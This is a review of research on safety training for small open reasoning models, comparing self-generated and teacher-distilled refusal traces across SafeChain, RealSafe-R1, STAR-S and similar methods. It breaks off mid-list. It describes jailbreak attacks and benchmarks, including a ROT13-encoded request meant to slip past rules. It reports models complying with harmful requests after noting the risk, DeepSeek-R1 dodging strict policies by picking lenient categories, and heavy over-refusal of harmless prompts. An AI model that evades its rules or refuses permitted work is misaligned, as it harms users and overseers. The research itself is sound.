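# Self-generated and teacher-distilled safety reasoning traces for small open models

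## Safety training for small reasoning models

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published DeepSeek-R1 together with its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so anyone could download and run it. Much smaller open models followed, including the DeepSeek-R1-Distill series and Alibaba's Qwen3 series. Most experiments on safety reasoning use models from these two series with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, compared with 671 billion for DeepSeek-R1.

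Safety training is further training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and still help with the rest. For a reasoning model, the training examples can include reasoning about the purpose of the request and whether to comply, as well as the refusal. These datasets range from a thousand examples to tens of thousands, so in practice a model generates them, either a larger one such as DeepSeek-R1 or the small model to be trained. Researchers disagree about which source produces the safer and more capable model.

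### Traces, and how a model learns from them

A reasoning trace is the text a model generates between the request and its answer. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) write the process as T, A = M(x, C) in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*. The model M takes a prompt x and any context C, and returns intermediate reasoning T and an answer A. Open models usually enclose the trace in a pair of tags and put the answer after the closing tag.

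The wording of a reasoning trace can change whether a model refuses. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) had four open models each write five traces for each of 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts, then five answers per trace. Answers that shared a trace agreed with one another much more than answers that shared only a prompt. Sometimes the first sentence of the trace determined the outcome. On one prompt, chosen because its outcomes varied so much, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model almost always complied when the trace opened with "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft", but never complied in fifteen tries when it opened with "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft". The wording of training traces may therefore affect safety as well as style.

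Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest way to teach a model to write particular traces. The trainer collects N examples, each made of a request x, a trace t and an answer a, and adjusts the weights θ so that the model becomes more likely to produce that trace and answer when it receives that request. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, write out the standard loss, the quantity that training reduces. In the present notation it is

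$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log f_\theta(t_i, a_i \mid x_i)$$

where f is the probability that the model assigns to the trace and answer given the prompt. The formula is the average negative log-likelihood of the training texts. A model generates text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), so the logarithm splits into a sum over tokens. A token to which the model already gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and a token with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. Training pushes hardest on the surprising tokens. The surprise may lie in the judgement, a refusal where the model would have complied, or merely in the turn of phrase, and the loss has no term that separates the two.

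An invented example shows the difference. Suppose the request is: "My neighbour's dog barks all night. What can I put in its food so it sleeps?" A trace in the manner of a large teacher might run:

> The user wants to sedate someone else's dog. Doing this without the owner's knowledge could poison the dog and is probably illegal, so I should not name substances or doses. The complaint about lost sleep is legitimate. I will briefly decline to help with sedation, then suggest talking to the owner, keeping a log of the noise, or complaining to the local authority.

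A small student, left to itself, might write:

> Okay, so the user can't sleep because of a dog. They want to put something in its food. Wait, it's not their dog. That could make it sick. So I shouldn't say what to use. Maybe they can talk to the neighbour, or try earplugs.

Both traces reach the same decision and could lead to the same answer, but a student that trains on the first must also learn its vocabulary and order of presentation.

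### Why reasoning models need safety training again

Developers usually build a reasoning model by training an existing language model further, which can weaken the original model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. This is partly because of what the training rewards. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the reasoning stage of DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning rewarded only accuracy, format and consistent use of one language, so a refusal earned nothing extra. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a second stage aimed at helpfulness and harmlessness, but no such stage is documented for the smaller models trained on R1's outputs.

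In tests reported in *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025), R1-distilled models with 7 to 32 billion parameters answered nearly all of the safe requests but refused fewer than a fifth of the unsafe ones. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a comparison of 32 open models by researchers at Huawei, links post-training and distillation (training one model on another's outputs) to a loss of safety. But the three safest models in that comparison were all reasoning models, so reasoning does not by itself make a model unsafe.

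Repairing the damage weakens the model's reasoning, an effect that *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) named the safety tax. Newer models and datasets have replaced the ones used in its March 2025 experiment, but later papers still start from it. The experiment trained two versions of s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built on Alibaba's Qwen-32B-instruct, for five passes over 1,000 safety examples. One version learned from harmful requests in SafeChain, a dataset with long traces by a DeepSeek model. The other learned from DirectRefusal, a dataset made by adding the same short trace, "I should not answer this question!", before each of a set of existing refusals.

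| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-instruct, before reasoning training | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.70 |
| s1.1-32B, after reasoning training | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.40 |
| s1.1-32B + DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.80 |
| s1.1-32B + SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.80 |

The first four columns show the percentage of correct answers. The last shows the percentage of answers to 1,000 harmful questions from the BeaverTails dataset that a classifier labelled harmful. DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered the reasoning average by 30.9 points and left the model worse at mathematics and science than Qwen-32B-instruct had been before any reasoning training. SafeChain halved the harmful answers and lowered the reasoning average by 7.1 points.

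Training on SafeChain lowered LIMO-32B's GPQA score by eight points without making the model safer, as its harmful share went from 29.5 to 30.5%. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B lost only one point. Huang and colleagues guessed that it lost less because the SafeChain traces came from a related model and were therefore closer to its own distribution. But its harmful share fell only from 50.7 to 42.1%, so the smaller loss may simply reflect a small change in behaviour. The team used only supervised fine-tuning and left open whether reinforcement learning causes the same loss.

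*SAVeR²* (2026) formally defines the tax as max(0, J(θ₀) − J(θ)), where J(θ₀) and J(θ) are the model's reasoning scores before and after safety training. For DirectRefusal in the table, the tax is 63.40 − 32.49 = 30.91 points. The tax depends on the model and the choice of reasoning tests as much as on the safety data, so it can vary for the same method.

Safety training can also make a model less helpful. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026) describes over-refusal as a frequent result, in which the model refuses both harmful and harmless prompts more often.

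### What the tests measure

*ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) evaluates Qwen3 and DeepSeek models on three collections of harmful requests, one of harmless requests and four tests of reasoning. This evaluation is typical of recent work.

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest of the harmful-prompt collections, with 510 behaviours that break laws or widely held norms, from cybercrime to harassment. Of these, 400 use only text and the rest need an image. The team built it to compare attacks, prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, and scored each attack by the share of test prompts that produced the behaviour.

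StrongREJECT is smaller and stricter about what counts as harm. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) chose 313 forbidden prompts, across six categories, that are specific enough for the answers to be checked. Their scorer gives zero for a refusal and otherwise averages ratings of how specific and how convincing the answer is. Lee and colleagues use the prompts but replace the scorer with a safe-or-unsafe label. A rambling, useless answer would score close to zero on the original scale but may still be labelled unsafe, and this difference could matter a good deal for models with under a billion weights.

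*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduced WildJailbreak, a dataset of 262,000 prompt-response pairs. Some requests are direct, and others are disguised using tactics that real chatbot users had tried. Both kinds include harmful and benign versions. The dataset is used for both training and testing. SafeChain takes its prompts from WildJailbreak, and ThinkSafe reuses SafeChain's prompts, so a good WildJailbreak score for either may partly reflect training on similar requests.

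*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) measures how often models refuse safe prompts. It contains 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as "How can I build a weapon in Minecraft?", and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. Meta's Llama 2 chat model, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts. Lee and colleagues use only the safe prompts, so each refusal raises the over-refusal rate by 0.4 percentage points.

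A safety guard model scores most of the responses. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to read a conversation alongside a list of forbidden categories, such as violence, weapons, self-harm and criminal planning. It outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, the categories violated. Lee and colleagues use a later version, Llama Guard 3, for the three harmful collections. Guards make mistakes, and Xie and colleagues checked by hand for responses that theirs had wrongly flagged. Mazeika and colleagues warn that a method that optimises a metric can raise the score without improving what the metric is meant to measure. This risk arises wherever the same guard both filters the training data and scores the test.

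Reasoning scores are usually pass@1, the chance that a single attempt solves a problem. Lee and colleagues estimate it from eight attempts per problem on AIME 2024 (competition mathematics), GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH500 (harder mathematics) and GPQA (graduate-level science). They allow up to 32,768 tokens per attempt, while Xie and colleagues allow 5,000 for trace and answer together. A model that reasons at length may reach the lower limit before finishing, so the two sets of scores are not comparable.

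Xie and colleagues also mostly report safe rates, where higher is better, while Lee and colleagues report harmful-response rates, where lower is better. Subtracting from 100 converts one into the other. The "safety average" in *ThinkSafe* is the mean of three harmful-response rates and the XSTest over-refusal rate, so models with similar averages can behave very differently. On Qwen3-0.6B, DirectRefusal scores 43.9 and SafeChain 45.3, but the DirectRefusal model refuses 83.6% of the harmless XSTest prompts, while the SafeChain model refuses none of them and gives harmful responses to 72.8% of StrongREJECT prompts.

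### How far a trace lies from the student

Much of the debate over whether the student model or a teacher should generate the traces is about how much the traces differ from the student's own output. Researchers measure this difference with KL divergence and perplexity.

KL divergence measures how much a model's probability distribution over texts, Q, differs from a source distribution, P. It is the average, over texts drawn from P, of the logarithm of each text's probability under P divided by its probability under Q. It is zero when P and Q are identical, and swapping them generally changes its value. Perplexity is calculated for a particular text, as the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to each token. A perplexity of 4 means that the model's average uncertainty was equivalent to choosing among four equally likely tokens.

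- **KL divergence:** a teacher opens its traces with "First" or "Okay" equally often, and a student does so with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9; KL(teacher‖student) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) ≈ 0.51.
- **Perplexity:** if the student gives the two tokens of a phrase probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, the perplexity is 1/√0.36 ≈ 1.7; with 0.5 and 0.02 it is 1/√0.01 = 10.

Lee and colleagues use the fact that a student's expected loss on a source's texts equals the source's entropy (roughly, how varied its writing is) plus the KL divergence from the source to the student. High perplexity can therefore mean that the student and source are mismatched, or just that the source's writing is varied. They found that the student predicted its own traces more easily than teacher-written ones.

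How closely the training text matches what the student would write also depends on when the text was produced. Off-policy training uses fixed texts. In on-policy training, the student generates text throughout training and the trainer scores or corrects it, which takes more compute. A dataset that the student wrote before training matches its output well at first, but less well as its weights change.

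Trainers also choose how much of the model to alter. Full fine-tuning updates every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes a weight matrix W and learns a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 32, the correction has about 262,000 trainable numbers, against 16.8 million in W. Huang and colleagues used full fine-tuning, and s1.1-32B's reasoning score fell by 30.9 points after training on DirectRefusal. Lee and colleagues used LoRA at rank 32, and Qwen3-8B scored 1.9 points higher after the same kind of training. The models, prompts and tests also differ, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gap is due to LoRA, but it is a reason not to attribute every large drop in reasoning to the traces.

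### Who writes the trace?

*Safety for Whom?* (2026) briefly describes two ways to produce safety reasoning traces. SafeChain distils long traces from a stronger external model. ThinkSafe has the target model write its own traces under a temporary instruction to refuse, and a guard model then filters them.

An external teacher may be more competent than the student. Yamaguchi and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1's own safety stage used a reward model trained on 106,000 labelled prompts, and a model as large as DeepSeek-R1 may recognise a disguised harmful request that a model a hundred times smaller misses. If the student cannot recognise what is wrong with a request, its own trace will not explain the problem, and a filter can only discard that trace.

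Safety reasoning traces that the student model generates itself already resemble its usual writing, so training on them can in principle shift its decision to refuse and leave the rest of its reasoning mostly unchanged. This depends on the small model being able to recognise harm even when it complies. Lee and colleagues' central hypothesis is that small models have this ability, but they concede that base models without earlier safety training may not.

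## Deliberative alignment: a model writes traces from a written policy

*Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how OpenAI trained o1 and its other o-series models on safety reasoning written by the same kind of model before it had any safety training. Several open pipelines have since adapted the method. Older methods also started from written rules. In Constitutional AI, for instance, a model uses a list of principles to label training answers, but the student learns only from the labels. OpenAI wanted its models to learn the text of the rules and reason from it when they receive a request.

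### From policy to training data

The procedure has six steps.

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data.
2. This model receives a safety-related prompt, along with the policy text for that prompt's category, and writes a trace and an answer.
3. A reward model that also sees the policy scores the result, and OpenAI keeps only the good examples.
4. OpenAI deletes the policy from each example, which leaves the prompt, the trace and the answer.
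5. The helpful-only model from step 1 trains on these examples by supervised fine-tuning.
6. In reinforcement learning, the model answers more prompts, and the same reward model scores its responses with the policy in view.

People write the policy but do not write or label any responses. The same model writes the traces in step 2 and learns from them in step 5, so the traces are self-generated in this original form, although the reward model is a separate judge.

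The finished model reasons about the policy without having it in the prompt. In a sample published by OpenAI, a user sends o1 a request in ROT13, a cipher that shifts each letter by thirteen places, and tells it not to print the decoded message. In its trace, o1 decodes a question about untraceable payments for a pornography site, "so the cops can't find me". It then considers the policy, classifies the request as seeking help to break the law, treats the cipher as an attempt to get around the rules, and refuses.

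### Why the policy has to go

With the policy in the prompt, a model can write "this would facilitate wrongdoing" by copying from it. Suppose the model gives a key word in that sentence a probability of 0.9 with the policy present and 0.02 without it (the numbers are invented). If the policy stayed in the training example, the word would add about 0.1 to the loss and the weights would hardly change. With the policy removed, the word adds about 3.9, and training can reduce that loss only by storing the rule in the weights, along with the kinds of request it applies to.

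This technique is called context distillation. Write s for the policy, M for the model that writes the traces and f for the student. Before any filtering, the student's expected loss on a request x is

$$H\big(M(\cdot \mid s, x)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(M(\cdot \mid s, x)\,\|\,f(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

where H is the writer's entropy. When training starts, M and f are the same model, so the KL term measures only the effect of the policy. It falls to zero if the student comes to write without the policy exactly as it would have written with it. If a different model writes the traces, the KL term also includes the differences in style between the two models.

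Because the student learns the policy only through the traces, it is unlikely to learn a rule that no trace applies.

Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024), in the paper behind OpenAI's announcement, ran ablations, experiments that remove one part of a method to see what it contributes. They found that supervised training on the traces gave the model a strong initial tendency to reason about safety, and that reinforcement learning then refined this reasoning. In OpenAI's main comparison, o1 resisted StrongREJECT jailbreaks and answered harmless XSTest prompts better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. This comparison is less useful for judging the method because those models differ from o1 in much more than their safety training.

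### When another model writes the traces

Most open versions have a stronger outside model write the traces. STAR-1, for example, is a dataset of traces that DeepSeek-R1 wrote under safety policies. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) note in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* that the model that learns can be the reasoning model itself, as at OpenAI, or a different one, as in three later papers they cite. But their abstract describes deliberative alignment as distillation from stronger reasoning models, which is not what OpenAI did. The name now covers both versions, and a result for one may not hold for the other.

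In their own experiments, they paired seven teachers with six students and found that the students kept some of their old behaviour. When a student gave an unsafe answer, it often gave safe answers in more than half of eight attempts at the same prompt. The unsafe answers were also closer to what the student would have written before training. They tried generating eight answers and choosing the one whose internal representation least resembled the original model's. This reduced the attack success rate by 28 to 35% on three benchmarks, but it also lowered scores by 7.6% on GSM8K and 11.4% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

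Mou, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SaRO*, use an outside model, GPT-4o, to write all the reasoning in their fine-tuning data. They use a template to instruct it to restate the request, check for violations of safety policies, and then reflect on and correct its reasoning. The students are ordinary language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which did not previously write long traces.

A second stage uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses. For a preferred response w and a rejected response l, it minimises

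$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(w)}{\pi_0(w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(l)}{\pi_0(l)}\right)$$

Here π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ is the probability under a copy frozen before this stage, σ is the logistic function, and β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the frozen copy. The loss falls as the model's preference for w over l increases relative to the frozen copy's.

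Mou and colleagues built the pairs from 580 harmful requests that already had safe and unsafe answers. GPT-4o wrote reasoning for the safe answers, and a Qwen2.5-72B model without safety alignment wrote reasoning for the unsafe ones. GPT-4o then divided the unsafe reasoning into steps and inserted a safety reflection at different points. Training favours traces where the reflection comes earlier.

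Llama 3 8B had a harmful-response rate of 39.8% on WildJailbreak after training on safety questions and answers without reasoning. Adding GPT-4o's reasoning to the training data lowered the rate to 23.4%, and the full method lowered it to 13.8%. Over-refusal on XSTest also fell, from 14.6% to 7.8% and then 7.4%, so the model was not simply refusing more. Training on reasoning clearly helped, but the experiment did not test reasoning written by the student itself, so it does not show whether the choice of writer matters.

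### An open model that writes under given rules

*STAR-S* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the closest open counterpart to OpenAI's original method, though it uses somewhat larger students, the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and Qwen3-14B. It uses five safety rules based on OpenAI's specifications, plus general rules on helpfulness. Each model reads the rules and writes traces for 5,000 WildJailbreak prompts and 1,000 ordinary ones. WildGuard, a safety guard, filters the traces, and the model then trains on the remaining ones without seeing the rules.

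STAR-S adds three things to this basic recipe. First, some traces begin with a passage from the model's own earlier, unsafe reasoning, which the model has to continue. The opening of a trace can decide whether a model refuses, so this gives it practice in recovering from a bad opening. The loss skips the unsafe passage so that the model does not learn to write it. Second, if the model still fails to refuse, it gets a hint that the request is harmful and that the reasoning so far may be flawed. Third, the fine-tuned model writes a new set of traces, and the original model trains on those in a second round, which produces the main results.

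Wu and colleagues also gave the same rules to three much larger models and trained the students on the traces those models wrote. The scores below are the average percentage of safe responses on six collections of jailbreak prompts.

| Source of the safety behaviour | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 21.9 | 20.8 |
| Rules in the prompt, no training | 84.4 | 83.8 |
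| Own traces, plain context distillation | 81.1 | 87.4 |
| Traces by GLM-4.5 | 88.7 | 87.2 |
| Traces by Kimi-K2-Thinking | 87.4 | 89.2 |
| Traces by DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 92.9 | 91.5 |
| Own traces, full STAR-S | 93.6 | 95.8 |

(For the last figure the paper also prints 94.15, but its six component scores average 95.8.)

The second and third rows show how much of the policy's effect remained after the policy was removed. The DeepSeek model lost 3.3 points and Qwen3-14B gained 3.6, so context distillation kept nearly all of the benefit.

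Wu and colleagues conclude that self-taught reasoning matches or beats distillation from advanced models, but this holds only for their full method, which adds unsafe openings, hints and a second round. In the plain version, the DeepSeek model's own traces did worse than those from all three outside models, and Qwen3-14B's own traces did as well as GLM-4.5's but worse than those from the other two. The plain runs on outside traces lacked the additions, so the additions may explain the advantage better than which model wrote the traces.

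The models lost little general ability. Across two mathematics tests, a knowledge test and a science test, the DeepSeek model's average fell from 91.0 to 90.6 and Qwen3-14B's stayed at 92.2. But both models already averaged above 90 before this training, so a harder test such as AIME might reveal a larger loss.

The content of the policy mattered too. When the policy left out the general rules on helpfulness, over-refusal rose from 11.6 to 15.9% on the DeepSeek model and from 14.1 to 18.7% on Qwen3-14B, while safety hardly changed. A model given only prohibitions writes traces focused on reasons to refuse, and a student trained on those traces learns the same pattern.

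The nearest evidence for smaller students using a full policy comes from models that answer without a reasoning trace. In *PolicyAlign*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained instruction-following models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The student answers a harmful prompt without seeing the policy, while a copy of the student with the policy in its context assigns probabilities to each next token. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the copy's. A stronger outside model writes the prompts but none of the answers.

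On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this reduced harmful responses on WildJailbreak from 62.3% to 12.4%, and the MATH500 score rose slightly from 53.4 to 54.2. Fine-tuning on safe answers written by the outside model made the student about as safe, with 13.7% harmful responses, but its MATH500 score fell to 40.4. The 3-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. So even small models can use a written policy well enough to teach themselves. The comparison does not isolate the effect of which model wrote the training text, because one method trains on output the student generates during training and the other on fixed texts.

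No published experiment appears to have given a full human-written policy to a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters or fewer and then trained the model on its own traces. ThinkSafe covers those sizes, but it gives its student models a one-sentence instruction to refuse, with no policy.

### When the model also writes the policy

A fixed policy may not cover new kinds of attack. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) argues that varied example cases generalise better than a fixed list of rules, and applies reinforcement learning to the model's own reasoning about such cases. *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) keeps a written guideline but has the model derive it from cases. The method, SGASA, uses Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The results here come from a revised version of the paper.

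The process starts with a small, balanced set of harmful and harmless prompts whose labels come from existing datasets. The Qwen3 model writes more prompts like them and checks their labels by majority vote over repeated attempts. It drafts a guideline that separates the two groups, applies it to 100 prompts of each kind, and rewrites it after seeing up to eight harmful prompts that it answered and eight harmless ones that it refused. After four such revisions, the method keeps whichever of the five versions has the highest score

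$$q(g) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{refusal rate on harmful prompts} + \text{answer rate on harmless prompts}\big)$$

on a separate set of prompts. The same model then writes traces and answers with the chosen guideline in its prompt, and trains on them with the guideline removed.

No outside model writes any of the training text. A rule-based check keeps only refusals to harmful prompts and answers to harmless ones. Unlike OpenAI's reward model, this check does not test whether the response follows the policy, so a trace with poor reasoning passes if the model refuses or answers as required. GPT-4o is used only at the end, to evaluate the models and analyse the guidelines.

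On WildJailbreak, the guideline worked very well as long as it stayed in the prompt.

| | Harmful responses, 8B | Over-refusal, 8B | Harmful responses, 14B | Over-refusal, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 51.4% | 3.3% | 47.6% | 3.8% |
| Guideline in the prompt | 4.3% | 3.8% | 7.6% | 3.8% |
| After fine-tuning, no guideline | 10.0% | 16.7% | 5.7% | 19.1% |

After fine-tuning on 200 examples of each kind, the models remained much safer than before, but refused four to five times as many harmless prompts. They seem to have lost some of the guideline's precision and become more ready to refuse in general. Beyond 150 to 200 examples of each kind, harmful responses kept falling, but over-refusal rose sharply. The over-refusal was concentrated in harmless prompts that closely imitate jailbreaks. On XSTest, the 8-billion-parameter model refused only 4.4% of harmless prompts.

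One of these refusals shows that a model's answer does not always follow its trace. The prompt asked for a whimsical farewell scene with a consensual embrace. The fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model reasoned that the user had stressed consent and that it should write the scene, but then refused. A round of DPO on the model's own correct and incorrect responses fixed this example but lowered over-refusal by only one percentage point overall.

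The 4-billion model was much worse at writing guidelines. With its own guideline in the prompt, it averaged 77.6 for safety and willingness to answer, compared with 86.0 with a fixed prompt based on OpenAI's usage policies. Its guideline treated a clearly fictional setting as a reason to answer, and many jailbreaks use fiction as a disguise. With the 8-billion model's guideline, it reached 92.8, so it could follow a better policy than it could write. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned only the two larger models, so they did not test whether a 4-billion model could also learn from its own traces under that better guideline.

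## SafeChain and RealSafe-R1: traces written by DeepSeek models

SafeChain and RealSafe-R1, two datasets from early 2025, use no written policy. In each case, a larger DeepSeek model writes the traces, and smaller models from the DeepSeek-R1-Distill series are trained on them. The larger models often answer harmful requests, so both teams had to find a way to get safe traces from them. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of how DeepSeek-R1 reasons, found that the model gave out harmful information more readily than DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without reasoning training.

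### SafeChain: five safe responses out of five

*SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) drew 50,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, with equal numbers of direct harmful, disguised harmful, direct benign and disguised benign requests. A DeepSeek model wrote five responses to each prompt, and Llama Guard judged their safety. *SafeChain* kept a prompt only if all five responses were safe, then picked one of the five at random as the training example. The final dataset has 40,000 examples, of which 22,112 answer benign prompts.

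DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a 70-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, generated the SafeChain traces. Some later papers correctly name this model, but others name the full DeepSeek-R1. Jiang and colleagues write that they used "R1-70B", which their list of models gives as the short name for the distilled model. The full model has a separate entry.

The smaller model that generated traces was less safe on direct requests, responding safely to 55.3% of StrongREJECT prompts, compared with 84.7% for the full DeepSeek-R1. The rates were closer on disguised WildJailbreak prompts, at 67.2% for the smaller model and 62.8% for DeepSeek-R1.

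The five-out-of-five rule is strict. If the writer responds safely to a prompt with probability p, and the five attempts are independent, the prompt is kept with probability p⁵, which is 59% for p = 0.9 and 3% for p = 0.5. The classifier agreed with human labels on 88.2% of 272 test responses, and the rule guards against its mistakes because it is unlikely to mislabel five unsafe responses in a row as safe. The rule also discards prompts that the writer answers safely on only some attempts, and a student would probably learn the most from these.

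Jiang and colleagues trained two students on SafeChain. For comparison, they trained the same students on answers without reasoning traces, which OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had written to the same prompts. The table shows the percentages of safe responses on two safety tests and of correct answers on MATH500 and LiveCodeBench, a test of competitive programming.

| Student and training data | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench |
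|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, untrained | 36.4 | 49.6 | 83.4 | 39.3 |
| with SafeChain | 53.4 | 61.2 | 83.6 | 39.6 |
| with GPT-3.5 answers | 95.2 | 96.8 | 79.4 | 14.5 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, untrained | 46.6 | 48.8 | 86.6 | 40.4 |
| with SafeChain | 62.3 | 62.8 | 83.2 | 40.5 |
| with GPT-3.5 answers | 98.1 | 97.2 | 70.0 | 17.4 |

Training on SafeChain preserved the students' programming ability, but they still gave unsafe responses to more than a third of the harmful prompts. Training on the GPT-3.5 answers made them safer but weakened their programming. Jiang and colleagues attribute the preserved ability to SafeChain's resemblance to the data that originally taught these models to reason. However, the GPT-3.5 data was written by a different model and also lacks reasoning traces, so the comparison can't separate the effects of these two differences.

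SafeChain's claim that it preserves reasoning on every benchmark is too strong. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter student's score fell from 40.0% to 33.3%, while the 8-billion-parameter student's rose from 16.7% to 43.3%. Each score comes from a single attempt per problem, with the model always picking its most likely next token. When the RealSafe-R1 team later tested the same 8-billion-parameter models with random sampling and several attempts, the score instead fell from 50.6% without SafeChain training to 40.5% with it.

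Jiang and colleagues also tested the 7-billion-parameter model without SafeChain training, forcing it to begin with an empty trace so that it answered without reasoning first. It responded safely to 99.7% of StrongREJECT prompts and 89.2% of WildJailbreak prompts, far more than after training on SafeChain. The model could evidently refuse already, and its own reasoning made it less likely to do so. Training on SafeChain's traces only partly corrected this. The later ThinkSafe and OPSA papers retest SafeChain as a baseline for their methods, which train the student on its own writing.

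### RealSafe-R1: an instruction to refuse

*RealSafe-R1* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used the full DeepSeek-R1 to write its traces. The team had noticed that the model often identified a risk in its trace and complied anyway. When asked how to hold a large event without alerting the police, its trace mentioned that hiding the event might be illegal, but it then recommended encrypted messaging and no public promotion. The team inferred that DeepSeek-R1 could identify the risk but lacked a clear specification of how to respond.

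Supplying safety policies, as OpenAI had done, did not work well, because DeepSeek-R1 sometimes avoided the stricter rules by assigning a request to a more lenient category. The team therefore chose only requests that plainly call for refusal and put a short general instruction before each. The instruction was to watch for illegal or unethical risks while reasoning, to refuse explicitly if they were very apparent, and otherwise to do as the user asked. This is a form of refusal steering, in which an instruction to refuse shapes the training data but does not appear in the training examples.

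The harmful requests came from two public collections, PKU-SafeRLHF and JailbreakV-28k. The team discarded every response without an explicit refusal, which left 10,000 examples for direct requests and 5,000 for jailbreaks. This filter checked only for a refusal, so it would pass a trace that discussed harmful details before refusing.

Five student models were trained on the data for one pass. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the scores before and after training. StrongREJECT uses its original scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better. PAIR is an attack in which another model keeps rewording the request in response to the target's replies. The last column is the mean score on MATH500, AIME 2024, GPQA and LiveCodeBench.

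| Student | StrongREJECT, plain | StrongREJECT, PAIR | Safe XSTest prompts fully refused | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.62 → 0.00 | 0.48 → 0.02 | 18.0% → 72.0% | 40.8 → 38.8 |
| 7B | 0.44 → 0.00 | 0.61 → 0.11 | 8.4% → 88.8% | 59.5 → 58.5 |
| 8B | 0.36 → 0.00 | 0.71 → 0.25 | 6.8% → 35.6% | 55.4 → 54.6 |
| 14B | 0.30 → 0.00 | 0.72 → 0.15 | 4.8% → 23.6% | 68.0 → 69.1 |
| 32B | 0.25 → 0.00 | 0.73 → 0.27 | 4.8% → 18.8% | 71.0 → 69.9 |

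All five students stopped complying with plain harmful requests and became much harder to jailbreak. The claim in the paper's subtitle, safety "without Compromising Reasoning Capability", is nearly right. The paper's average includes TruthfulQA, a test of whether answers are true, on which scores rose by three to eight points at every size. Without TruthfulQA, the average fell by 0.8 to 2 points for four of the five students, and all five got slightly worse at programming. These losses are small compared with the 30.9 points that s1.1-32B lost with DirectRefusal.

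The serious drawback was over-refusal. The 7-billion-parameter student refused almost nine in ten harmless XSTest prompts, although Zhang, Zeng and colleagues call the increase slight. Even the 32-billion student refused to answer "How do I best execute a risky plan?" The researchers suspect the cause is a lack of benign prompts in the training data. A student that sees only refusals can reduce its loss by refusing everything. The smaller students over-refused most, but size may not be the only reason, because DeepSeek built the 1.5- and 7-billion models from Qwen's mathematics models and the others from general ones.

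RealSafe-R1 also compares its 8-billion-parameter student with SafeChain's. The SafeChain model refused only 0.4% of the safe XSTest prompts but fully complied with 63.5% of the unsafe ones, close to the 66.0% for the model before safety training. The RealSafe model complied with 10.5% of the unsafe prompts and refused 35.6% of the safe ones. Different DeepSeek models wrote the two sets of traces, but the instruction to refuse and the share of benign examples also differed, and those differences seem more likely to explain the opposite errors.

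### Why safe responses can teach unsafe behaviour

A third team, Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025), used one model to write the traces and varied its instructions. In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, they combined 200 harmful HarmBench questions with 20 jailbreak templates and had DeepSeek-R1 respond to the 4,000 prompts with no safety instruction. They removed unsafe responses with ReasoningShield, a guard model that judges both the trace and the answer. They then trained student models on 1,000 of the safe responses plus 100 answers to harmless XSTest prompts.

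This data helped surprisingly little. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the success rate of PAIR attacks fell only from 66 to 54%. On Qwen3-14B it went from 92 to 90%. The team examined the traces and found five risky patterns:

- The trace shows no awareness that the request is harmful.
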